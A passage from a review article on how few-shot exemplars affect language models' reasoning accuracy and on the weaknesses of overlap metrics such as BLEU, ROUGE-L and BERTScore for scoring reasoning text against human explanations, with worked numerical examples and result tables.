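As Wang and colleagues say themselves, these results also don't rule out that models can learn a method from a prompt. Grade-school arithmetic is a poor test of this, because if a model already knows how to solve a problem, damaging the worked examples won't matter much. GPT-4o did far better than chance on the artificial grammars described earlier, using rules it could only have learned from its prompt.

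### Changing the numbers

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided exemplars into symbols (such as numbers and names), patterns (such as equations), and the ordinary text that connects them. Most of their published tests used a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters. It solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems with answers-only exemplars and 27.4% with exemplars that included worked steps. When Greek letters replaced the numbers in the worked exemplars, so that Shawn started with α toys and got β more from each parent, it solved 25.7%, which preserved 90% of the gain from worked steps.

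This is not strong evidence against learning a method, because the altered exemplars still show which quantities to add, in algebra instead of arithmetic. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection, noting that most of these exemplars are still correct because the question changed along with the working.

The results on other tasks were less uniform than the headline suggests:

| Task | Answers only | Normal steps | Altered steps |
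|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 71.1% | 93.7% | 92.1% with a placeholder for the activity; 79.7% with invented people and activities |
| Working out dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 37.4% with a placeholder for every date; 44.5% with dates after the year 3000 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 61.8% with Greek letters; 80.0% with larger numbers |

When placeholders replaced the dates, less than half of the gain remained. This makes sense, since "Today is DATE" followed by another "DATE" no longer shows any calculation. Changing the dates to ones after the year 3000 gives better evidence for the "form" explanation. One of the altered exemplars gives 31 April as the day after 30 April, yet accuracy barely changed, so the model was probably not learning the calendar from its prompt.

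The sorting result shows another way an exemplar can help. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the larger numbers helped by making the task clearer, since a list that runs from 1 to 9 could be an example of sorting or counting, while 11, 23, 34 and 48 can only be sorting. They also found that it hardly mattered whether the equations in the exemplars were true, but that removing either the patterns or the text eliminated the benefit of the steps.

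### The marking error

All of these tests used models from 2022 or earlier. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exemplars still help newer models with maths, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, and several others. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a formatted box, so "zero-shot" in the paper's results means a prompt with no exemplars but still with an instruction to write steps.

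Two widely used evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, can mark correct GSM8K answers wrong. They take the last number in an output as the answer, which often fails when the model boxes its answer and then keeps writing. In one case, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the script extracted 12 and marked the response wrong.

The original marking script took the last number in the output as the model's answer. This favored few-shot prompts, because each exemplar ends with a sentence like "So the answer is 6", and a model that copies this ending puts its answer last. Under this marking, few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot prompts. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the boxed number instead, zero-shot accuracy rose above all the few-shot scores.

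That first comparison was unfair because they corrected the marking only for the zero-shot outputs, and some few-shot outputs may have lost marks in the same way. They then used the corrected script to mark both kinds of output on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. They tried several ways of choosing eight exemplars from the training data, including at random, by similarity to the question, and by number of steps. The few-shot prompts mostly did no better than the zero-shot prompt.

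Changing the number of exemplars didn't help much either. With Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, few-shot prompts occasionally scored higher than zero-shot on GSM8K, by only about 0.2 points (roughly three of 1,319 questions). On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse than zero-shot. The fair comparison supports the paper's main conclusion for these models, but not the large zero-shot advantage that the first comparison suggests.

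### Do newer models ignore exemplars?

In another test, Cheng and colleagues masked parts of the exemplars with "xxx", first the question, then the question and the working, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy on GSM8K fell with each step and ended at the zero-shot level. The closing phrase still helped when it was almost all that remained.

This test seems to have used the original marking, so it mostly measures how often the script could find the answer. It is good evidence that exemplars made answers easier for the script to find, but it can't show how much they helped the model reason.

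Another test, using the corrected marking, replaced half the words in the exemplars' working with "XXX", shuffled the words, or replaced all of them. Accuracy usually changed little, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the words missing than with the exemplars intact. Even gibberish did little harm, but intact exemplars gave these models little or no benefit to begin with, so there was little or no gain to lose.

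The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. Their attention maps, which show how much each position in the text draws on every other position, indicate that Qwen2.5-7B gives the exemplars little weight. But attention weights are weak evidence about what affects an answer, and the paper's error counts suggest that exemplars do have an effect. Llama 3.1-8B got almost exactly the same GSM8K score with eight exemplars as with none, but many of the questions it got wrong were different. The two prompts had 91 errors in common, while 92 occurred only without exemplars and 91 only with them.

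The exemplars changed the model's output on many questions, helping on some and hurting on about as many others. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because the program always picked the most probable next token.

### Better exemplars and weaker models

Cheng and colleagues tested whether ordinary exemplars are too simple for models that can already write better solutions themselves. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters exemplars written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The R1 solutions included self-checks. These exemplars generally did better than the traditional ones, but they beat the zero-shot prompt in only a few cases, such as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH. The models also did not adopt R1's self-checking.

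With corrected marking, exemplars did significantly raise the accuracy of weaker models, namely LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, and the much smaller LLaMA3.2-1B. LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which are newer than the two 7B models and only slightly larger than LLaMA3.2-1B, did best without exemplars. The benefit depended on how capable the model was, and size was only a rough guide to that.

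Cheng and colleagues argue that the gains for weaker models must come from better reasoning, since they had removed the marking error. This is plausible, because exemplars with steps also beat the bare step-by-step instruction by 14 points on MultiArith in 2022, when models were weaker. But it isn't certain, because a weak model may fail to follow the instruction to write steps or to box its answer, and an exemplar can fix either problem without teaching it any maths. Settling this would require repeating the invalid-steps test on these models with the corrected marking.

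For reasoning models, the available advice is to leave exemplars out. R1's developers found that few-shot prompts consistently worsened its performance. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) repeats the advice and recommends a zero-shot prompt or one that sets out the stages of the task. But DeepSeek-R1-32B's near-perfect SyntaxBench scores show that exemplars don't always do serious harm.

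R1 did learn from worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning before the main reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had already become good at maths without such examples, so here too their purpose was largely to make the text more readable.

### What exemplars do to the text

Exemplars can change a model's writing a great deal even when there is no final answer to improve. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, had GPT-4o turn the output of SHAP into prose. SHAP explains a prediction by calculating how much each input raised or lowered it. For example, a living area of 2,090 square feet might add about $16,400 to a predicted house price.

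GPT-4o also graded the results. "Accuracy" meant that the text agreed with the SHAP output, which is closer to factuality than to answer accuracy. "Completeness" meant that the text left nothing out, and "fluency" meant that it matched the style of some hand-written examples. The conciseness grade came from a formula based on word count. All four grades ran from 0 to 4.

| Hand-written exemplars | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
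|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 3.69 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |

Most of the change came with the first exemplar. Without one, GPT-4o wrote long sentences with figures like "16382.07 units", while the hand-written versions said "about $16,000". The rise in fluency is almost automatic, since the grader compared the text with the same kind of writing that GPT-4o had been shown. The length limit for conciseness also came from the exemplars. (Scores for resemblance to a human explanation can rise for much the same reason.)

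Accuracy fell to 3.11. The grader passed or failed each text as a whole, so this means that 78% of the texts passed, down from 100%. Some of the failures were the grader's mistakes. For example, it failed a correct statement about mushrooms.

Others probably came from copying. In one dataset about malicious PDF files, the hand-written exemplars used phrases like "larger total size". GPT-4o had no information about the size of other files, so it could copy the phrase but not verify it. Zytek and colleagues describe this as a problem for the grader, which didn't have the information either. But a text that calls a file large with no basis for comparison makes a claim its input doesn't support, so failing it seems reasonable.

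Filtering the exemplars might reduce the problem. Zytek and colleagues generated extra exemplars and kept only those with top grades for accuracy and completeness. They reported an accuracy grade of 3.80 with three of these and one hand-written exemplar. But the grades they give for individual datasets in their two best settings average only 3.21, so it is unclear whether filtering restored any accuracy.

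### When exemplars supply missing information

Some tasks depend on conventions that the question doesn't state. For example, CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting clinical trials, requires abstracts to give the eligibility criteria for participants. If an abstract says only that the trial studied children of parents with a history of depression, deciding whether that meets the requirement depends on knowing the convention.

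In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, Laï-king and Paroubek (2025) tested models on 4,272 pairs of an abstract and a question. The accuracy of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from 2024, rose with the number of exemplars in its prompt, and rose further when the exemplars included explanations. To illustrate their best method, which reached 85% accuracy, they use an abstract for which experts had answered yes to a question about criteria. With one or three exemplars, Mixtral answered no because the abstract didn't state the criteria explicitly. With five, it said that the criteria could be inferred and answered yes.

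Every exemplar asked the same question as the test item, but about another abstract, so the exemplars could show how strictly the experts applied that criterion. An arithmetic exemplar, such as the one about Leah's chocolates, gives no comparable information to a model that can already add and subtract.

The exemplars may also have taught the model something less useful, the usual answer for each criterion. For some criteria, nearly all the abstracts had the same correct answer, and the criteria on which the model was most accurate were mostly of this kind. A model that sees five exemplars with the answer "no" can do well on these by answering "no" again. Laï-king and Paroubek mention this possibility but didn't test it. Random labels, as in Min and colleagues' experiment, would be a good test, because here they should lower accuracy considerably if the model is learning either the experts'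 standards or the usual answer.

They also compared human-written explanations with ones generated by Llama 3, using one exemplar each, and the human-written ones gave better accuracy. But the human-written exemplars came from the article that introduced the standards, so the abstracts also differed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that human writing caused the higher accuracy.

### Explanations of the model's own mistakes

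In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) used a model's errors on training questions to decide what to put in its prompt. They grouped similar errors and took a typical one from each group. A person then wrote an explanation of each chosen error and revised it until the model gave the right answer when shown the explanation. GPT-4o mini condensed these 4 to 11 explanations into a short set of rules, which went into the prompt for every new question.

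In one GSM8K problem, 88 dogs are in a park. Twelve are running, "half of them" are playing with toys, and a fourth are barking. The model took half of the 12 running dogs and answered that 67 dogs were doing nothing. Given an explanation that "them" meant all 88 dogs, it reached the expected answer, 10. The model's arithmetic was already correct, and the explanation supplied the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence.

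This method tests what a small number of examples can contribute, although its final prompt contains rules instead of solved examples and so isn't few-shot prompting in the usual sense. The table shows the average change in score compared with zero-shot step-by-step prompting, across eleven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. CounterBench questions are about what would have happened if one event in a causal chain had been different. ReasonIF measures whether the reasoning text follows an instruction, such as writing only in capitals, so its scores reflect form and not answer accuracy.

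| Source of the rules | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations, checked on the model | +8.7 | +1.5 | +12.0 |
| Explanations from GPT-4o mini, unchecked | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Correct solutions without explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

Correct solutions to the same questions gave almost no benefit, so the gain came from explaining what had gone wrong. It is less clear that the checking was essential, because the checked and unchecked explanations also had different writers. The gain on GSM8K was small, as expected if these models already know the maths and only need help with the occasional ambiguous sentence.

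Avsian and colleagues also tried an ordinary exemplar, the most similar training question that the model had already solved, with the model's solution. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.2 points on average, more than their own method, which seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. But almost all of the gain came from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which rose from 24.8% to 40.2% and from 50.3% to 69.4%. For the other nine models, the average change was 0.1 points.

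The larger of those two gains is surprising, because Cheng and colleagues found that the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did best without exemplars. Scoring may again be the reason. Avsian and colleagues counted an output as wrong if it didn't put the answer between a particular pair of tags. Each exemplar was a solution that had passed this test, so it showed the model where to put the tags. Without a count of outputs with missing tags, we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain came from better reasoning.

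Retrieved exemplars raised accuracy on CounterBench by 5.6 points, and rules from human explanations did better. Under one set of rules, the model had to change only the event in question, keep the other facts fixed, and work out what follows. Without that convention, even a model that reasons well could misread a question about hypothetical events.

This information is partly about the task and partly about a particular model's habits. Avsian and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B rules they had derived from its own mistakes on CounterBench or from those of ten other models. Its accuracy rose by 8.1 points with rules from its own mistakes and by an average of 3.6 points with rules from the other models.

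## How is reasoning text scored against human explanations?

A cheap way to score reasoning text is to have a person write one explanation per question and have a program measure how closely a model's text resembles it. The usual measures, called overlap metrics, come mostly from machine translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines what a good output has to convey. Good explanations can vary more in content. Kayser and colleagues (2021) give an example in *e-ViL*, a benchmark of explanations for questions about images. Two good reasons for answering yes to "Is the girl happy?" are that she has a big smile and that her team just scored a goal, but these explanations have hardly any words in common.

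### What the metrics calculate

As before, $r$ is the reasoning text. The reference explanation is $g$, and $|r|$ and $|g|$ are the two lengths in words.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ it takes the share of the model's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{w} \min\big(\text{count}_r(w),\, \text{count}_g(w)\big)}{\sum_{w} \text{count}_r(w)}$$

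The sums run over the different n-grams $w$ in the model's text. The minimum is called clipping, and it stops a text from earning credit by repetition. If the reference contains "the" three times, a text that consists of 18 copies of "the" gets 3/18, not 18/18. BLEU then combines the precisions for runs of one to four words and multiplies them by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1-|g|/|r|}\big) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

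BLEU needs its brevity penalty because precision alone would favour very short texts. Apart from this penalty, BLEU doesn't measure how much of the reference the text covers. It doesn't count synonyms as matches, and a text that shares no run of four words with the reference scores zero unless the program smooths the counts.

BLEU scores also depend on the program that calculates them. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) got a score of 29.01 out of 100 for a set of explanations that the set's creators had scored at 33.7 with another tool.

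ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If its length is $L$, then precision is $L/|r|$, recall is $L/|g|$, and the score is their harmonic mean, F1:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{|r|+|g|}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead defines ROUGE-L as recall alone, so adding words to a model's output never lowers the score. Under either definition, ROUGE-L ignores synonyms and counts every shared word equally, whether it is "the" or the number the whole argument depends on.

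BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its context. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text:

$$P = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(r_i, g_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(r_i, g_j)$$

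The score is again the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$, with lengths now in tokens. Comparing embeddings gives credit for paraphrase. But words used in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, including opposites such as "more" and "less", and different numbers.

BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow range. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of story continuation, compared 32 set-ups and found that BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08 on a ten-point scale, while grades from language models ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. A BERTScore of 0.85 can therefore look high even when it is among the lowest in a comparison. Some researchers rescale BERTScore for this reason.

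Sentence-embedding similarity turns each whole text into a single embedding. The score is the cosine of the two embeddings, $\cos(\mathbf{e}_r, \mathbf{e}_g)$, or a rescaled version of it. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, uses $[1+\cos(\mathbf{e}_r, \mathbf{e}_g)]/2$, so two texts with a cosine of 0 still get 0.5. A single embedding captures the topic of a whole argument well, but one wrong step may barely change the embedding.

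None of the four formulas contains the question or the answer key. All they measure is how similar two texts are.

### A wrong text that scores 0.83

Suppose a model has to check whether a steel tube meets a minimum thickness. The 18-word reference explanation is "The tube is 25 mm thick which is more than the 20 mm minimum so the design complies".

One model outputs "The tube is 15 mm thick which is less than the 20 mm minimum so the design fails". This also has 18 words, three of which differ from the reference: "15" instead of "25", "less" instead of "more", and "fails" instead of "complies". The other 15 words are in the same order, so $L = 15$. Precision and recall are both 15/18, so ROUGE-L is 0.83, even though the text gives the wrong thickness and the wrong verdict.

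Another model outputs "Yes 25 exceeds the required 20", which is correct and complete. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is "25 the 20", so $L = 3$. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/18, and ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / (6 + 18), or 0.25.

BLEU also scores the wrong text higher, and by a wider margin. The first text has precisions of 15/18, 12/17, 9/16 and 6/15 for runs of one to four words and no brevity penalty, which gives a BLEU of 0.60. The second shares no two-word run with the reference, so without smoothing it gets 0.

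The example is invented, but milder versions of the problem occur in real data. Schuff and colleagues show several models' explanations of why two sentences contradict each other. In the first sentence, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by, and in the second he performs a mime act while angry people glare. One model wrote "Happy people are not angry people", which is a fair reason. Another wrote "a man can not be playing and a mime at the same time", which is garbled. The human reference mentions both the accordion and the mime, and ROUGE-L against it is 0.28 for the fair explanation and 0.33 for the garbled one.

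### How well the scores track human ratings

To check how well a metric matches human judgment, researchers have people rate a set of explanations and calculate the correlation between these ratings and the metric's scores. The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. For both, 1 means a perfect positive correlation and 0 means no correlation.

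Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain three cause-and-effect diagrams, such as one of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Other people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers dropped explanations that raters disagreed on, leaving 142, and used top-rated ones as the references.

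Kayser and colleagues collected ratings of 3,566 explanations written by four models on three sets of questions about images. Raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer. The three sets were VQA-X, which has fairly simple questions; e-SNLI-VE, in which the model decides whether a sentence fits an image; and VCR, which requires inferences about film scenes, such as what a character would do next.

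| Spearman correlation with human ratings | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinciu and colleagues, informativeness | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Clinciu and colleagues, clarity | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Kayser and colleagues, VQA-X | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Kayser and colleagues, e-SNLI-VE | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Kayser and colleagues, VCR | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

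BERTScore had the highest correlation with human ratings across Kayser and colleagues' three datasets combined, at 0.29. If scores and ratings are roughly bell-shaped, this means they would favor the same explanation in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlations with human judgement were lowest on VCR, where those for BLEU and ROUGE-L were not statistically significant. Kayser and colleagues point out that VCR's explanations are more speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing.

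METEOR matches single words and penalises scattered matches. It was the worst metric for informativeness in one study and close to the best in the other, so a metric that works on one kind of explanation may not work on another.

Clinciu and colleagues' data also contain a pair of explanations much like the tube texts. Their third diagram shows how a harvest and a subsidy affect a product's cost, and how cost affects whether people buy it. The explanation "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" got 2 out of 7 for informativeness and a ROUGE-L of 0.24. A longer explanation got 7 out of 7 on both ratings but a ROUGE-L of 0.12. Both explanations had a BERTScore of 0.20.

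Correlations are low partly because people disagree about explanations, and no metric can closely track noisy ratings. Even after dropping the contested explanations, Clinciu and colleagues found only fair to moderate agreement between raters. The rated texts were all written by people, so the results may not carry over exactly to text from a model.

### Comparing whole systems

Schuff and colleagues tested whether a metric that is unreliable for single texts could still rank systems correctly, since errors on individual texts partly cancel out in an average. They collected 500 ratings for each of seven systems that decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain why. The systems' BLEU scores ranged from 18.84 to 29.01, but people did not rate the explanations of the highest-scoring system significantly better than those of the lowest.

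That doesn't prove the two were equally good. The ratings were yes-or-no judgements from crowdworkers, and Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses because they came in too fast. The crowdworkers did rate one system with a BLEU of 27.09 significantly above two with scores just under 20, as BLEU would predict. More worryingly, the human-written explanations used as references ranked in the lower half of the eight sets rated, though not significantly below any other. If the references are no better than the texts being scored, resembling them more closely hardly makes a text better.

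Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, report a case where the metric and the ratings moved in opposite directions. They prompted OPT-13B, an open language model, to explain the answers to commonsense questions from the ECQA dataset, then had a second model make the explanations shorter and more to the point. Raters scored both versions from 1 to 3.

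| ECQA explanations | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness (human rating) | 1.73 | 2.59 |
| Sufficiency (human rating) | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| Factuality (human rating) | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| BLEU-4 | 3.15 | 2.78 |
| BERTScore | 84.38 | 85.02 |
| Average length | 27.5 | 15.5 |

The rewriting lowered BLEU, although every human rating rose. BERTScore rose, but by less than a point. On a second dataset, of sentence pairs like those Schuff and colleagues used, the rewriting raised both BLEU and the human ratings, so the two don't always conflict.

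The same researchers plotted human ratings against ranges of BLEU and BERTScore on ECQA. Both metrics matched the human ratings well for grammar but clearly diverged from them for sufficiency (whether the text explains why the answer is right) and conciseness. Many explanations with low BLEU scores got good ratings. The match on grammar may be weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods averaged at least 2.88 out of 3 for grammar, so good ratings would appear in any range of the metric.

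In the fact-checking experiments in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), annotators similarly gave the better overall ranking to explanations from the system with the lower ROUGE scores, though they often disagreed with each other.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly cover text other than reasoning, but they show the same weaknesses. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that studies often found metrics correlated inconsistently with human judgement, or not at all.

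*BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic tasks, found very poor correlations for BLEU and ROUGE and somewhat better ones for BERTScore. Exact word matching is harder in Arabic because one word can take many forms. The correlations generally improved when a language model first extracted a short answer from each output, which suggests that the text around the answer was partly responsible for the poor correlations. Extracting the answer doesn't help when the surrounding text is what needs to be scored.

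A metric can rank texts fairly well and still score them far too high. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested whether metrics can detect changes of meaning in rewritten legal sentences. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human judgement of the metrics tested, but it rated 82% of the sentence pairs higher than people did. In law, as in the tube example, changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

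In one exception, *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that METEOR, which some researchers consider obsolete, correlated surprisingly well with human ratings of answers based on retrieved documents.

### Which texts go into the average

Before averaging a metric over a benchmark, researchers have to decide what to do with the reasoning text for questions that the model got wrong. They can score it like any other text, leave it out, or give it zero. Let $s_i$ be the overlap score on question $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $N$ be the number of questions. Then the three averages are

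$$S_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i s_i}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad S_{\text{zero}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i s_i$$

The last is the same as answer accuracy multiplied by $S_{\text{correct}}$.

With ten questions and three imaginary models, each way of averaging can produce a different winner:

| Model | Correct answers | Text score when correct | Text score when wrong | All texts | Correct only | Zero for wrong |
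|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | **0.80** | 0.32 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C | 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.45** |

Model A gets few answers right, but its explanations for those are very good. Model B's explanations resemble the references whether or not its answers are right. Model C is the most accurate, but its wording is further from the references.

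The ranking of real models can also reverse depending on whether explanations for wrong answers are excluded or scored as zero. Kayser and colleagues compared two systems, RVT and PJ-X, on VQA-X using human ratings instead of an overlap metric. On correctly answered questions alone, RVT's explanations scored 67.1 and PJ-X's 65.4. But RVT answered only 68.6% of the questions correctly and PJ-X 76.4%, so when explanations for wrong answers scored zero, PJ-X led by 49.9 to 46.0.

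Scoring every text gives a model credit for arguments like the first tube text, which resembles the reference but supports the wrong answer. Scoring only the texts that come with correct answers avoids that, but then each model is scored on different questions, and a model that gets only easy questions right is scored only on explaining those. Kayser and colleagues considered using only the questions that all the models got right, but rejected this because the weakest model would determine which questions counted. They also note that a later model might not get the same questions right.

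The correct-only average can be particularly misleading when comparing two prompts for one model. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly with the first prompt, and its explanations for those six score 0.7. With the second prompt, it writes the same ten explanations but also correctly answers two harder questions it had missed, whose explanations score 0.4. The average falls from 0.70 to about 0.63, although the explanations did not change and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points.

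When explanations of wrong answers are scored as zero, the overall score can rise just because accuracy did, so the rise isn't evidence of better explanations. This method also assumes that an explanation of a wrong answer is worthless, which Kayser and colleagues call a simplification. A model might set out a problem well and make a mistake only in the last line. To know what a prompt did to the reasoning text, readers need at least the accuracy and the explanation score for correct answers alone, and preferably the score for wrong answers as well.

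### When overlap is informative

Similarity to a reference explanation is a more useful score when good explanations have to look alike. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tested models on German law exams, where answers follow a strict form. For each rule, the writer states what they will examine, defines the legal requirements, applies them to the facts, and concludes. Good solutions also cite the same sections of the law and use the same set phrases.

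BLEU scores for 45 exam solutions had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the average grade from human reviewers. People wrote 30 of the solutions, half of them with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. The correlation was 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR. It was only 0.32 for sentence-embedding similarity, which was available for 22 of the solutions, perhaps because all the solutions to a case are about the same thing. The usual finding is the opposite, that embeddings track human judgement better than shared words do.

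The sample is small, and the reviewers could see the reference solution, so some agreement with a reference-based metric was likely. Longer solutions tended to get higher grades and higher metric scores, and the correlations weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers controlled for length. The reviewers' average grades were fairly reliable, which made them a stable basis for comparison with the metrics.

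Overlap scores matched grades much less closely on the short legal questions in the same benchmark, which don't require the full exam form. The correlation was 0.13 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE, though the only grades available for these questions came from a language model.

In BenGER, overlap also ranked whole systems well. On 581 published exams, BERTScore's correlation with the model's grades was only 0.37 for individual solutions but 0.97 for the ranking of the twelve systems. Those systems' average grades ranged widely, from 36 to 62 out of 100, while the systems in Schuff and colleagues' study were all between 89% and 92% accurate. All twelve were also given the same detailed instructions about form, whereas two prompts that ask for different styles of explanation would give different instructions.

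Having several references helps when a question allows more than one good explanation. The usual practice, which *Beyond Imitation* (2026) follows with BERTScore, is to compare the text with each reference and keep the best score. Suppose the tube question had a second reference, "Yes because 25 exceeds 20". The short correct text shares four words with it, so its ROUGE-L rises from 0.25 to 0.73. But the wrong text keeps its 0.83, because it still matches the first reference and adding references can't lower a text's best score.

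The references also have to be complete. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025), which compares generated thoughts of fictional characters with those in the original books, found that its references were often accurate but left things out. A model then loses precision for adding a correct point that the reference omits. If people's explanations of a task differ greatly, as Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) warn in their survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a model trained on them can't be expected to do any better. A simple check is to score one person's explanations against another's. If that gives a ROUGE-L of 0.3, a model that also scores 0.3 is as close to the reference as a second person would be.

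Another approach keeps the reference but compares steps instead of words. *THINK-Bench* (2025) has a language model split the reasoning into steps and match them to a list of key steps. Recall is the share of key steps that the reasoning covers, and precision reflects how many of the reasoning's steps are correct and relevant. A metric from Golovneva and colleagues uses the score of the reference step that the model's text matches least well, so a good average can't hide a missing step.

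A score based on matching steps depends little on wording, but it still depends on which solution the reference uses. Under strict matching, a model that solves the cafeteria problem by adding before it subtracts matches neither step of a reference that subtracts first.

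## Why can overlap scores rise while accuracy does not?

A benchmark's average overlap score includes the texts that come with wrong answers. If exemplars make all of a model's texts read more like the human references, the average rises even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Splitting the average

Let $A$ be answer accuracy, $m_c$ the mean overlap score of texts that come with correct answers, and $m_w$ the mean for texts that come with wrong ones. The average over all texts is

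$$S_{\text{all}} = A\,m_c + (1-A)\,m_w$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and its reasoning has a mean overlap score of 0.40 when the answer is right and 0.30 when it is wrong. Its overall average is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.36. Exemplars then teach the model the length and phrasing of the reference texts, which adds 0.15 to both means. The average rises to 0.51 with no change in accuracy. If accuracy had instead fallen to 50%, the average would still have risen to 0.50.

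With $A'$ for the new accuracy and $\Delta$ for a change, the total change is

$$\Delta S_{\text{all}} = (m_c - m_w)\,\Delta A + A'\,\Delta m_c + (1-A')\,\Delta m_w$$

Accuracy affects the average overlap score through the first term, and the size of the effect depends on the gap between the two original means. Here the gap is 0.10, so a 10-point fall in accuracy lowers the average by only 0.01, while the new wording raises it by 0.15. A model that answered every question wrongly with the new wording would average 0.45, higher than the 0.40 it would average if it answered every question correctly with the old wording.

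Giving zero to texts with wrong answers makes accuracy count for more, but the score can still rise while accuracy falls. In the example, accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, while the score rises from 0.24 (0.6 × 0.40) to about 0.28 (0.5 × 0.55).

### Where the extra overlap comes from

Output length alone can change an overlap score substantially. If a model writes 80 words and 15 of them match a 20-word reference in order, its ROUGE-L is 2 × 15 / (20 + 80), or 0.30. If adding one exemplar shortens the output to 25 words, 12 of which match in order, the score rises to 24/45, or 0.53, even though fewer words match. Exemplars also supply stock phrases, such as "so the design complies", which can match the reference whether or not the design complies.

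Overlap can also come from the question. People tend to restate the facts of a question when they explain an answer, and a model can do the same without working anything out. In the earlier steel tube example, "The tube is 25 mm thick and the minimum is 20 mm" has a ROUGE-L of 0.60 against the reference, although it gives no verdict.

The few words that determine the answer, such as "more" or "less" in the tube example, have less effect on the overlap score as texts get longer. An explanation that matches a 48-word reference except for one such word still has a ROUGE-L of 0.98.

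Putting the answer before the explanation also weakens the link between overlap scores and accuracy, because the model writes its explanation too late to affect its answer. The exemplars can still affect both, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### Science questions with lectures and explanations

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a benchmark of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school science courses. Most questions come with a human-written lecture, which gives general background and averages 125 words, and a human-written explanation of the answer, which averages 48 words. The researchers tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) on 4,241 of the questions, with captions in place of the images. In the main experiments, GPT-3 always answered first, then wrote "BECAUSE" and its justification.

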